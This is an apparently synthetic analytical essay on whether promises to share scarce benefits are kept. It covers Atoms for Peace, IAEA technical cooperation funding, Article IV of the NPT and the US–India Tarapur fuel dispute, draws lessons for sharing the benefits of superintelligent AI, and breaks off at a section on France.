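# How well promises to share scarce scientific benefits have been kept: nuclear technology, pandemic vaccines, genetic resources and superintelligent AI

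## What a promise to share is, and when it can be believed

Benefit-sharing means giving others part of the goods, money, access or knowledge that a resource or technology yields. The holder is the state, company or body that controls the benefit, and a recipient is a party to whom the holder has promised a share. Holders have made such promises about nuclear technology, products developed from other countries' plants and microbes, influenza and COVID-19 vaccines, and more recently artificial intelligence. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" first among its principles, and Google DeepMind says its mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). Many such promises are pledges, meaning public promises that no court or contract enforces.

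The AI promises extend to systems that nobody has built yet. Suppose a company or government promised that everyone would share in the benefits of its AI, then came to control one far more capable than any person. Outsiders might doubt the promise, because the group might by then need them less than any earlier holder of a scarce benefit needed outsiders. Older promises about other scarce benefits are the closest thing to evidence, because enough time has passed to check what was delivered.

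Such a system is easiest to reason about if it only gives advice. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines the safety of an "Oracle AI", which does nothing in the world except answer questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom allows in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that an oracle could be a mere tool or an agent confined to answering, and thinks that whoever can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI too. The holder of a superintelligent advisor could share an answer, such as the design of a drug, and keep the machine. Sharing the machine, or the knowledge of how to build it, would be a far larger gift, because it could also help the recipient build a generally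 capable AI.

### What there is to share

A promise to share can cover goods, access, money or the ability to produce. Goods include vaccine doses and reactor fuel. Access is permission to use something the holder keeps, such as a laboratory or an AI model reached over the internet. Money usually means a share of the proceeds. The ability to produce includes the recipe and whatever training, equipment and materials a recipient needs to make the product locally. Dennis and colleagues sort proposals for sharing AI into similar categories: development resources (computing power, data, talent), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds.

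The value of a promise to a recipient depends a good deal on what the holder can take back if it changes its mind. A holder cannot take back doses it has delivered, but it can stop sending more, and it can withdraw access at any time. Money for other countries usually needs fresh approval at home, and the record on aid is discouraging. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. The ability to produce is the hardest to take back, which makes it valuable to recipients but worrying to holders, who cannot recall a widely distributed AI system if it turns out to be dangerous. It is also easy to share in name only, since training data and algorithms are of little use to a country without the computers and engineers to exploit them.

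Economists make two further distinctions. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A vaccine dose is both, because it protects only one person and whoever stores it can withhold it. The recipe for the vaccine is non-rival, because a second factory can follow it without preventing the first from doing so. It is excludable only while secrecy or a patent protects it. A paid database is non-rival but excludable, because a thousand subscribers can read the same entry and the owner can lock out anyone without a password.

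A country that shares a rival good, such as vaccine doses, has less of it left for use at home. Sharing a non-rival good also involves a loss. The holder of a secret recipe can still use it after sharing it, but gives up its exclusivity value, which is the value it has because others lack it.

### The commitment problem

A holder often has good reason to make a promise and, later, good reason to break it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1987) begins his chapter on the subject with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when doing so is against his interest and the reasons that bound him no longer apply.

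*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same difficulty for superintelligence. While nobody knows who will develop it first, the United States and China could both prefer a deal in which the winner respects the loser's sovereignty and shares the benefits. Each would rather have a guaranteed 20% of power and resources than a 20% chance of controlling everything. But once one side has won, it no longer has an incentive to share, even if both governments signed the deal sincerely.

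*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a credible commitment as one that the other side believes the promiser will uphold. Game theorists use a stricter definition, in which the other side believes this because keeping the promise will be the rational choice when the time comes. The paper is about how the United States might assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, which is a promise to refrain, whereas benefit-sharing is a promise to give. The same analysis applies to both, because in each case a party that has become much stronger has to forgo a gain to keep a promise it made when it was weaker.

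A state that trusts a promise of shared AI benefits may cut back its own investment. Dennis and colleagues warn that if the holder then breaks the promise, the state could be more vulnerable and dependent than before.

### A condition for keeping the promise

A short inequality makes the problem easier to handle. It needs four quantities, with the first three in the same units of value to the holder:

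- *G*, the one-off gain from withholding the promised share;
- *P*, the penalty for withholding, such as damages, sanctions or a forfeited deposit;
- *V*, the value per period of continued cooperation with the recipients;
- *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1 for the weight that the holder puts on the next period relative to this one.

A holder who breaks the promise today gains *G*, pays *P*, and loses *V* in every later period. Next period's loss counts as *δV* today, the one after as *δ²V*, and so on, and this series adds up to [*δ*/(1−*δ*)]·*V*. The promise therefore holds while

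*G* ≤ *P* + [*δ*/(1−*δ*)]·*V*.

This is the credibility condition. Suppose *V* = 2, *δ* = 0.8 and *P* = 3. The multiplier on *V* is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so future cooperation is worth 8 and the right-hand side is 11. If the holder would gain 5 by withholding, it keeps the promise. If a pandemic or a security scare raises that gain to 20, it breaks the promise, even though its character and the wording of the promise have not changed. In the cases that follow, "pressure" means an event of this kind, which sharply raises the gain from withholding.

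These numbers are invented, but varying them shows what the promise depends on. If only the penalty changed, *P* would have to rise to 12, four times the original, for the promise to hold against a gain of 20. If the recipients have only an even chance of noticing that they were short-changed, and an unnoticed breach has no consequences for the holder, the limit falls from 11 to 5.5. If instead each period has a one-in-four chance that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons, such as a change of government, the effective *δ* falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the multiplier from 4 to 1.5. The limit is then 6, so a promise that looked safe at *G* = 5 is close to failing.

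Money spent in advance to show good faith is not in the inequality, because it is gone whether or not the holder delivers. Patell and Guest make a similar point about restraint, arguing that an aggressive state would pay the same sunk costs as a peaceful one, wait, and exploit its advantage later. They think escrow, where a state deposits assets that it forfeits if it breaks its word, is more likely to work. Escrow raises *P*, but the deposit has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the promise.

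### Where the condition comes from

The core of the inequality comes from *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980). In a self-enforcing agreement, a party stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. The injured party's only recourse is to end the relationship. No outsider judges violations or imposes penalties, so the *P* above is an addition to Telser's account.

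*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) helps explain why a promise might hold for years and then fail in a crisis, which Telser's rule does not explain by itself. It studies firms that tacitly keep prices high. In Rotemberg and Saloner's 1984 working paper, every firm sees the current level of demand before it sets its price. A firm can cheat by slightly undercutting the others and taking the whole market, but the others respond by competing prices down to cost from then on. A boom raises the immediate gain from cheating but not the later loss, which depends on average future demand, so the gain exceeds the loss when the boom is large enough.

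The firms can still keep some cooperation going at that point by settling for a lower price, which leaves less to gain by cheating, until demand falls. Bagwell and Staiger (1990), in *A Theory of Managed Trade*, applied the argument to governments. Two countries keep tariffs low because each fears the other's retaliation, and a surge in trade gives each more to gain by defecting. In their 1988 working paper, free trade survives up to a critical volume of trade. Above it, both countries raise tariffs just enough to remove the temptation to defect, and they continue to cooperate on a smaller scale.

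If benefit-sharing works in the same way, a promise that allows smaller shares in an emergency may last longer than a fixed one. If the gain from withholding is proportional to the amount promised, halving the share during an emergency cuts *G* from 20 to 10, below the limit of 11. This assumes that emergencies are rare enough to leave the future value of cooperation about the same. A reduced delivery in a crisis may therefore be a breach, or it may be the most that anyone could have sustained, and the way to tell is to check what the parties agreed beforehand.

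Most benefit-sharing differs greatly from these models, however. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms are identical, and Bagwell and Staiger's two countries can hurt each other equally, but a poor country that has not received its vaccines can hardly retaliate by withholding vaccines. Its leverage has to come from something else the holder wants, such as virus samples, access to forests, permission to inspect, or a market. Where recipients have nothing the holder wants, *V* is small and the promise depends on *P*.

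Superintelligence could make this asymmetry extreme. Repeated dealings keep states to their promises only if other states will still have chances to impose consequences, and Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive AI advantage might escape those consequences altogether. *G* would go up while *V* and *P* went down. With *V* at zero, the limit in the example falls from 11 to 3, so even the modest gain of 5 is reason enough to break the promise. Patell and Guest think a dominant state would still have something to lose, since it might care whether others saw it as a tyrant, but they doubt that this alone would make it keep its promise. They also note that rivals will be unsure whether such an advantage is possible or how long it would last, and that weaker assurances can be worth having given that uncertainty.

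### What the condition leaves out

Law enters the inequality only as part of *P*, which understates its role. A contract also specifies what counts as delivery and who decides, which Telser's parties have to judge for themselves. How much law adds between states is uncertain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. Few promises to share science fit that description.

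Treating a government as one actor with one *G* is a simplification too. Ministers answer to voters, who may be content for them to break a promise to foreigners. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for doing so, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Leaders also change, and a successor may never have shared the preferences that made the original promise believable. The aims of leaders who stay in office change as well, and Patell and Guest think the prospect of overwhelming power could itself make a government more aggressive.

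Norms are even harder to fit into this condition. Some officials keep promises because they think they should, and some scientists would publish a cure whatever their employer preferred. One can treat acting against such norms as a loss and include it in *P*, but then the condition risks becoming true by definition, because one could always infer which of *P* and *G* was larger from whether the promise was kept. The condition is useful only if there is some evidence about the size of the terms apart from the outcome, such as prices, export bans or what the holder had to lose.

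### The choice of cases

Nuclear technology, genetic resources, pandemic vaccines and the strongest AI models of 2026 are worth comparing because in each case a few holders controlled something that many others wanted, and some of them made public promises about it. In several cases, a crisis then meant that holders had to give up more to share. The older cases also matter because people designing institutions for AI keep borrowing from them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a partnership to spread access to advanced AI and compares it to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and to the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA attracts members by supporting peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and suggests that AI agreements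 might do the same.

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology has many critics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on the comparison, reports their usual objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that the differences can be informative too, for instance by showing why a policy that worked for reactors would fail for software. That seems right for promises to share, because differences in rivalry and excludability are part of what needs explaining.

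Selection is the more serious worry. Such a set excludes holders who never promised anything. Those who did promise were presumably more willing to share than the rest, so holders in general would probably have a worse record. The set also excludes proposals that failed early. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have had an international body control dangerous nuclear activities, but it never became a working arrangement whose delivery anyone could check.

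Other biases run the opposite way. Investigators study crises in which rich countries hoard vaccines, but not twenty years of routine training courses. Wasil and colleagues looked for an instance of suspected non-compliance in each of the five security agreements they studied, and reported one for each. This is a sensible way to learn how agreements come under strain, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. The cases are also not independent, since the United States and a handful of other rich countries are the holders in several of them. With so few cases, a tally of kept and broken promises would mean little. It is more informative to ask, within each case, whether delivery fell when the gain from withholding rose, and what the recipients could do about it.

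## Atoms for Peace and the IAEA's technical cooperation programme

The oldest of these promises dates from 8 December 1953, when US President Dwight Eisenhower gave his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He proposed that the governments with nuclear stockpiles give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. Fissile material, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium, can sustain the chain reaction that drives both reactors and bombs. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity for regions short of power.

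Eisenhower also hoped that the bank would reduce the stockpiles available for weapons. Uranium-235 is a rival good, so a kilogram in the bank could not go into a bomb, and in an arms race its holders had strong reasons to keep it. The offer let them do so, since Eisenhower named no quantities, expected the first contributions to be small, and asked governments to give only "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence".

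### The bank that never opened

Eighty-one countries approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, and the agency started work the following year. Its members were to declare what nuclear material they would make available and deliver it on request. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) gives the amounts they offered. Fischer had helped negotiate the statute and worked at the IAEA until 1981, so this is an insider's account, though often a critical one. The United States offered 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever other countries made available before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. With the American match, the total would have been 5,140 kg, nearly 99% of it from the United States.

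Almost none of it reached the agency. According to Fischer, the IAEA received only a few grams of fissile material, much later, for its laboratory, and never needed to build a store or hire guards. It did arrange some supplies between members. Japan made the first request, for three tons of natural uranium for a research reactor. The IAEA invited tenders, and Canada provided the metal free of charge. The IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* date the agreements to 24 March 1959. Only 0.71% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so the three tons contained about 21 kg of it, not separated from the other isotopes.

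The bank failed partly because few countries needed the material. Eisenhower had told the General Assembly that atomic power was already a proven capability, but commercial nuclear power did not arrive until the 1960s. Countries that did want a reactor found that dealing directly with the supplier was simpler, quicker and no more expensive.

The United States, the main supplier, also preferred bilateral deals because it could choose its partners, whereas the IAEA would have had to respond to any member, whatever its politics. The agency had also been slow to develop safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to detect diversion of civilian material to weapons. By the end of 1958, Fischer reports, the United States had concluded 45 bilateral agreements for nuclear assistance, Britain 12, the Soviet Union nine and Canada two. Sterling Cole, a former US congressman and the IAEA's first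 director general, complained that his own country's agreements were undercutting the agency.

It would be misleading to score all this as roughly zero delivered out of 5,070 kg promised. The American offer was real and hardly anyone took it up, while many countries got fuel and reactors by another route. What they lost was a supplier that could not pick and choose among them. (In 2010, as reported in Kyodo News' *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010), the members did agree to set up a fuel reserve, but as insurance against interrupted supplies.)

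The disarmament half of the plan failed more clearly. According to Fischer, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal grew from 50 to 1,700. He thinks nothing would have persuaded the Soviet Union to give up a significant part of its stock while it was still small. In terms of the credibility condition, the gain from withholding was already too large when Eisenhower made the offer.

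### What Article IV obliges suppliers to do

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, made nuclear sharing part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. Article IV covers the access to peaceful nuclear technology they could expect in return.

Its first paragraph protects every party's "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as the party obeys the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. The second commits all parties to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop those uses further, especially in countries without nuclear weapons, and must consider the needs of developing areas.

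Article IV is binding treaty law, but a breach would be hard to prove, so suppliers face little penalty for withholding technology. The article sets no quantity, price or deadline. It doesn't specify which technologies suppliers must provide or who judges whether an exchange is as full as possible. Refusing all peaceful cooperation with developing countries would be hard to defend, but a supplier that sells hospital equipment and refuses to sell an enrichment plant can argue that it has complied. The buyer cannot use Article IV to demand a particular item from a particular seller.

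Some proposals for AI are based on the same bargain. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a framework that O'Keefe (2024) modelled on Eisenhower's programme. Participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits broadly, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, such as advanced chips, to countries that don't join.

### From a request to a delivered project

Once it was clear that the IAEA would not become a bank for nuclear material, technical cooperation became its main way of sharing the benefits of nuclear technology. The programme gives members training, equipment and expert help. It began in 1958, a decade before the NPT, and at first offered only fellowships. Countries can take part without joining the treaty.

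A government first submits a Programme Note outlining the project it wants. The IAEA asked for notes for the 2028–2029 cycle by 31 May 2026, and advised governments to use their previous cycle's allocation as a guide when budgeting for new national projects. The project should fit the country's programme framework, a short list of priorities agreed with the agency. IAEA staff assess whether the proposal is technically sound. The Board of Governors, a committee of member states, then approves the programme.

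A government that receives help must also promise not to use it for nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosives or any military purpose. This requirement is in rules that the Board adopted in 1979, after India's 1974 nuclear test. Argentina, Brazil and India voted against the new wording. India then stopped taking part in the programme, except for some training courses, and Argentina stayed out until 1991.

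Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. If the fund cannot cover a sound project, the IAEA lists it in the hope that a donor will pay for it. Fischer points out that this lets donors favour countries that have joined the NPT, which the agency may not do with its own money. In 2024 the fund provided €101.0 million of the programme's €135.4 million in new resources, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Governments and organisations provided nearly all the rest in extra contributions.

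The agency provides visiting experts, equipment, fellowships and training courses. In 1995 equipment accounted for 39% of the programme, training and fellowships for 31% and experts for 27%. Fellowships were often the slowest part. Fischer writes that requests could take 18 months to process, and that fellows of certain nationalities were very hard to place even when they wanted to study agriculture or medicine.

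### Voluntary money

Members are legally obliged to contribute to the IAEA's regular budget, which pays for safeguards, staff and administration. Contributions to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary. Members agree on a target for the fund, and each has an indicative share, which in 2024 was 25% for the United States and 14.7% for China. Fischer gives figures up to 1995, and the IAEA's report for 2024 covers the most recent decade in the table.

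| Year | Target | Pledged | Paid | Paid as a share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $1.5m | $1.18m | $0.88m | 58% |
| 1963 | $2.0m | $1.44m | $1.19m | 60% |
| 1980 | $10.5m | $9.98m | $9.83m | 94% |
| 1985 | $26.0m | $23.3m | $15.7m | 60% |
| 1992 | $52.5m | $37.5m | $36.2m | 69% |
| 1995 | $61.5m | $47.7m | $46.4m | 75% |
| 2015 | €69.8m | €65.7m | €65.6m | 94% |
| 2020 | €88.1m | €81.6m | €81.4m | 92% |
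| 2024 | €96.0m | €92.2m | €91.2m | 95% |

For 2025, the share paid by the end of the year was 99.6%. The G-77, the main bloc of developing countries, cited this figure in a joint statement with China to the Board in June 2026 (G-77, 2026).

The worst shortfalls had different causes. In 1985 members pledged most of the target but paid only two-thirds of what they had pledged. In 1992 the problem was mainly low pledges. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the rouble had lost most of its value, and Russia and the other successor states could contribute very little. That shortfall arose because a large donor had become poor, rather than because anyone saw a new advantage in withholding nuclear aid.

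The recent record is much better, and the largest donors have mostly paid. In 2024 the United States and China each paid 98.6% of their shares, €23.7 million and €13.9 million. Of 177 members, 111 paid in full or more, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Many of those 50 were poor countries with tiny shares, but they also included Spain, whose unpaid share of €1.97 million equalled about two-fifths of the whole shortfall.

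These percentages overstate how well the programme met need, because the target is a negotiated sum and not an estimate of need. Members kept it at $2 million from 1962 to 1970. Fischer reports that the IAEA had never had to cancel or postpone an approved project for lack of money, largely because its staff forecast income so cautiously. The shortage instead affected requests that never became projects. The 1993–1994 programme, for example, included just over 80% of the requests the agency received. Advising governments to plan around their previous allocation probably also hides some unmet demand, since they have little reason to draw up projects they do not expect the fund to cover.

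Developing countries have tried repeatedly to make contributions compulsory. In 1980 Egypt, with support from India and others, proposed moving technical cooperation into the regular budget. The United States, the Soviet Union, western European countries, Australia and Japan resisted, and a working group failed to agree. Another group also failed to agree in the 1990s, and the Board then encouraged the agency's staff to look for money from national aid agencies and international lenders.

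Compulsory contributions might not have been much safer. The United States and China together owe about 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. Six months earlier, the voluntary fund had come within half a percent of its target. The regular budget is several times larger, so a government saves more by paying it late, and the legal duty to pay has not been enough to outweigh that incentive.

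### Why donors kept paying

Recipients had little to threaten donors with, but they had votes on the budget that paid for inspections, and richer countries wanted more inspections. Fischer says that richer countries supported annual increases in the fund's target to make a growing safeguards budget more acceptable to the G-77. In terms of the credibility condition, cooperation had a continuing value (*V*) to the holders, who would have gained little by withholding a few million dollars.

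Funding also started rising again in 1993, ahead of the conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT. Total resources for technical cooperation rose from $40.3 million in 1992 to about $63 million in 1995. Part of that increase was a recovery from the loss of Soviet money, so it was not all due to the conference.

In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent, so developing countries could no longer threaten to let it lapse. Members still paid more than 90% of the target in every year from 2015 to 2025, which suggests that this threat was not donors' only reason to pay. Donors still need cooperation with inspections, and keeping the promise still costs them little. The American share in 2024 was €24 million, a trivial sum for the US government. The record is therefore good evidence that holders will go on making small, regular payments for something they want, but much weaker evidence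 about what they would do if sharing became expensive.

### What recipients got, and what they did not

Most of the help has involved radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that doctors use to diagnose and treat disease and that scientists use as tracers. In the Sahel, IAEA teams used isotopes to trace and measure underground water. In 1988 the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae attack people and livestock, invaded Libya. The agency helped eliminate it by the sterile insect technique, in which large numbers of insects are sterilised with radiation and released so that their matings produce no young. Countries across the region benefited from the elimination without contributing to it. Plant breeders use radiation to create new crop varieties, and by the 1990s the agency wanted its projects to get these varieties to farmers rather than end with a scientific paper.

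Cancer care has become more prominent. In its statement, the G-77 praises Rays of Hope, which the IAEA launched in Africa in 2022 and has since extended to every region. The initiative has 18 "anchor centres", 11 of them in G-77 countries. Of the programme's activities, training has probably reached the most people. By the end of 1996, the agency had helped train more than 19,000 scientists, engineers and technicians through fellowships, and it had held 1,558 training courses since 1980.

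Recipients did not get the technologies that would have let them make their own nuclear fuel. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, to between 2% and 4% for the most common power reactors and usually to 90% or more for a weapon. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and a plant that can do either for a reactor can also produce material for a bomb. In 1977 the Board listed both as sensitive areas, along with heavy water production, plutonium handling and the manufacture of fuel containing plutonium. The decision required only safeguards on projects that contributed substantially to these areas, but Fischer reports that in practice the IAEA has given no assistance in them since at least 1977.

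The holders had earlier drawn the same line when sharing knowledge. According to the IAEA's *Decisive Years*, the second Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, in 1958, released information on most aspects of the civil fuel cycle except uranium enrichment. The holders kept enrichment methods secret because of what recipients might do with them, not because explaining them would have used up any of their own stock.

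### Whether the help contributed to weapons programmes

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested whether that concern applied to the IAEA's own projects. They assembled data on technical cooperation and separated assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle from the rest. They found that countries that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to have nuclear weapons programmes.

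This result is compatible with the agency's refusal to help with enrichment or reprocessing, because the fuel cycle also includes activities such as uranium mining. Fischer, writing before the study, thought it hard to imagine a military use for the agency's work in farming, medicine or hydrology. But he accepted that an engineer trained by the IAEA in radiochemistry might end up in a weapons programme, and that uranium found with its help might end up in a bomb.

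The link may not be causal, however. A government that wants the option of building a bomb has good reason to request fuel-cycle assistance, so the interest in weapons may have come first. Researchers can control for factors such as a country's rivalries, but not for intentions that its leaders kept secret. Few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also have a large effect on the estimate. The finding gives holders a reason to be careful about what they share, but not to withhold radiotherapy machines or pest control.

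### The argument in 2026

The G-77 and China told the Board in June 2026 that transferring nuclear technology to developing countries is the IAEA's main statutory function, and that its resources for doing so are still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". They welcomed the 99.6% payment rate, but noted that both total new resources for the programme and new contributions outside the fund had fallen in 2025. They complained that money and staff had not kept pace with the number of countries receiving help, especially compared with what the agency spends on work other than promoting nuclear technology. They objected to any suggestion that countries should have to meet nuclear security requirements before receiving a project.

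Donors respond that they already give a lot and want better results for it. In a statement to the Board, the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, put contributions from member states and the European Commission at more than €26 million in 2025. It called for clearer priorities, less duplication and verifiable indicators of results. The agency has evaluated its projects since 1983, and a 1987 review of 63 of them concluded that they were helping to transfer technology but often lacked trained local staff. This finding supports the donors' case for choosing projects more carefully.

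Developing countries have a stronger case that the funding is too small than that it is unreliable. The fund collects more than 90% of its target year after year, which makes it fairly predictable by the standards of foreign aid. But the target for 2024 was only €96 million for the whole world, less than a quarter of the €423.3 million that the IAEA recorded that year in compulsory contributions.

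## Nuclear suppliers after India's 1974 test

Most nuclear sharing took place through bilateral deals, which, unlike Article IV, often set specific terms. Canada and the United States had both made such deals with India before May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had given it. The test gave both suppliers a strong reason to withhold what they had promised, and they did so with other countries as well as India.

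### What India had promised

In April 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. India would supply the site and labour, and Canada would cover the external costs and train staff, according to the archive summary *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on unenriched uranium. The reactor, known as CIRUS, started up in 1960, and India built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel.

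India promised both suppliers that it would use their contributions only for peaceful purposes, but Canada had little means of checking. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) describes a confidential letter on the supply of Canadian fuel that a Canadian diplomat showed an American official. Under its terms, India's atomic energy commission would keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel, and both sides accepted that nobody could tell this apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor. The American said he thought Canada had no safeguards at all. The diplomat admitted, off the record, that by the time the issue had to be settled, Canada was too deeply involved to insist on safeguards. It feared that if it did, India would finish the reactor alone, and that a failure would damage Canadian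 prestige.

### Whether a "peaceful explosion" broke the promise

India called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had broken no agreement. The wording of the agreements gave this claim some support, because they said "peaceful purposes" and did not exclude nuclear explosives, which engineers at the time hoped to use for excavation and mining. The NPT rules out such explosions for countries without nuclear weapons, but India had never joined it. India had also been fairly open about its interest. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, noted that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had spoken publicly the year before about studying nuclear explosions for peaceful uses, and found no deception in this.

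The suppliers replied that no one can distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb. The United States told India in 1970 that it would not consider using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive a peaceful use. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). India therefore knew before its test how both suppliers interpreted the agreements. But a warning given 14 years after signing did not amend the agreements, and India had never accepted it.

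Judged only by the wording of its promise, India had a stronger case than the suppliers suggested. But the Carnegie Endowment (2006) reports that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. This weakens its case considerably, because such a test would have broken the promise even as India interpreted it.

Canada suspended all nuclear cooperation with India immediately after the test. It ended cooperation permanently in May 1976, after India refused stricter terms, the official Ralph Lysyshyn told a parliamentary committee (Canadian House of Commons, *Evidence*, 1998). The decision also covered two power reactors that Canada had agreed to supply in the 1960s. These had been under IAEA inspection, and the agency was confident that India had used none of their fuel in explosives. The Soviet Union replaced much of what Canada had stopped supplying.

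### The Tarapur agreement

The United States had made India a much larger commitment, to supply fuel for the Tarapur power station north of Bombay, which had two American reactors. Under a 1963 agreement, the US Atomic Energy Commission would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a limit of 14,500 kg of uranium-235. The agreement had a term of 30 years, to allow for construction and about 25 years of operation. The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Congress that it carried out a new policy of assuring foreign reactor operators of a long-term fuel supply.

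In return, India agreed to run Tarapur only on American fuel and plutonium made from it, to accept safeguards at the station, and not to use anything supplied under the agreement for military purposes. It could reprocess the used fuel in India only if both governments determined that safeguards would be effective. India had also turned down a French offer of reactors without safeguards, partly because the United States offered a favourable loan, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*.

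This was as firm a promise to share nuclear technology as a recipient could hope to get, since it specified the seller, buyer, quantity and period. It also made India dependent on a single supplier, so a refusal would do more harm than if India had been free to buy elsewhere.

After the 1974 test, the United States asked for an assurance that India would use the Tarapur fuel only at the power station. India gave the assurance, and deliveries continued.

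### How a later law changed the promise

President Jimmy Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. It required countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections of all their nuclear facilities, before they could receive American nuclear fuel. India accepted inspections at Tarapur and at other plants that used foreign supplies, but not at those it had built itself.

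Congress left the 1963 agreement in place but made each shipment under this 30-year commitment subject to a political decision. It did so by changing the test for the export licence that each shipment needed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent licensing body, had to refuse a licence if the buyer did not meet the new condition. The president could then authorise the export by executive order, on the ground that withholding it would seriously harm non-proliferation objectives or endanger American security. Congress could overturn his order within 60 days of session by a majority vote in both chambers.

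Carter's officials had foreseen the problem and, while Congress was drafting the bill, objected to imposing the rule on countries that had invested heavily in reactors expecting American fuel. They won a grace period, so the new condition would apply only to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier applications if the first export would occur after 10 March 1980.

The supplier applied in September 1978 and August 1979 to send fuel to Tarapur. Each application covered about a year's supply, and both shipments were planned for before the March 1980 deadline. The US government took so long over the applications that neither shipment left in time. The State Department argued that the grace period still covered them, because India should not lose its fuel through American delays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) read the law as barring any shipment that had not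 left by the deadline. The NRC noted in a paper that the State Department appeared to have changed its position, since one of its officials, Joseph Nye, had told Congress in 1978 that a buyer must have all its facilities under safeguards within two years if it wanted supplies after that.

On 16 May 1980 the NRC declined to issue the licences and passed the decision to Carter. He authorised the export of 39,718 kg of low-enriched uranium on 19 June.

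### Why Carter sent the fuel

India's leverage over the United States was the used fuel at Tarapur, which the Americans wanted to control. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, told hearings of the U.S. Senate (1980) that this fuel contained more than 1,000 kg of plutonium. India's position was that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer have to keep its side of the agreement. Rowen called the plutonium a kind of hostage and the demand for more fuel blackmail, though India would have called its position an ordinary consequence of an American breach.

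Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, gave this danger as one of his reasons for allowing the export. He argued that a refusal might let India claim it was free to reprocess the fuel, and would put the existing safeguards at risk. State Department officials added that if India ended the safeguards, it would be the first country to withdraw a plant from IAEA safeguards. They also worried about the United States' reputation as a supplier and about a Soviet offer to replace the fuel. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had also made good relations with India more valuable.

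In the credibility condition, the penalty *P* was the loss of India's own undertakings, and events in Afghanistan had raised *V*, the value of continued cooperation. Together they were barely enough for the shipments to proceed. On 18 September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block them. Six days later the Senate let them go ahead by 48 to 46, after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

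Senator John Glenn, who chaired the first day of the hearings, objected to the sale because India had refused the new condition for two years. He argued that if the United States made an exception in the law's first real test, it would find it very hard to refuse anyone else. By 1980 the United States had made two conflicting promises. It had told India that it would supply Tarapur until 1993, and had told everyone else that it would not supply countries without full-scope safeguards.

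### France takes over

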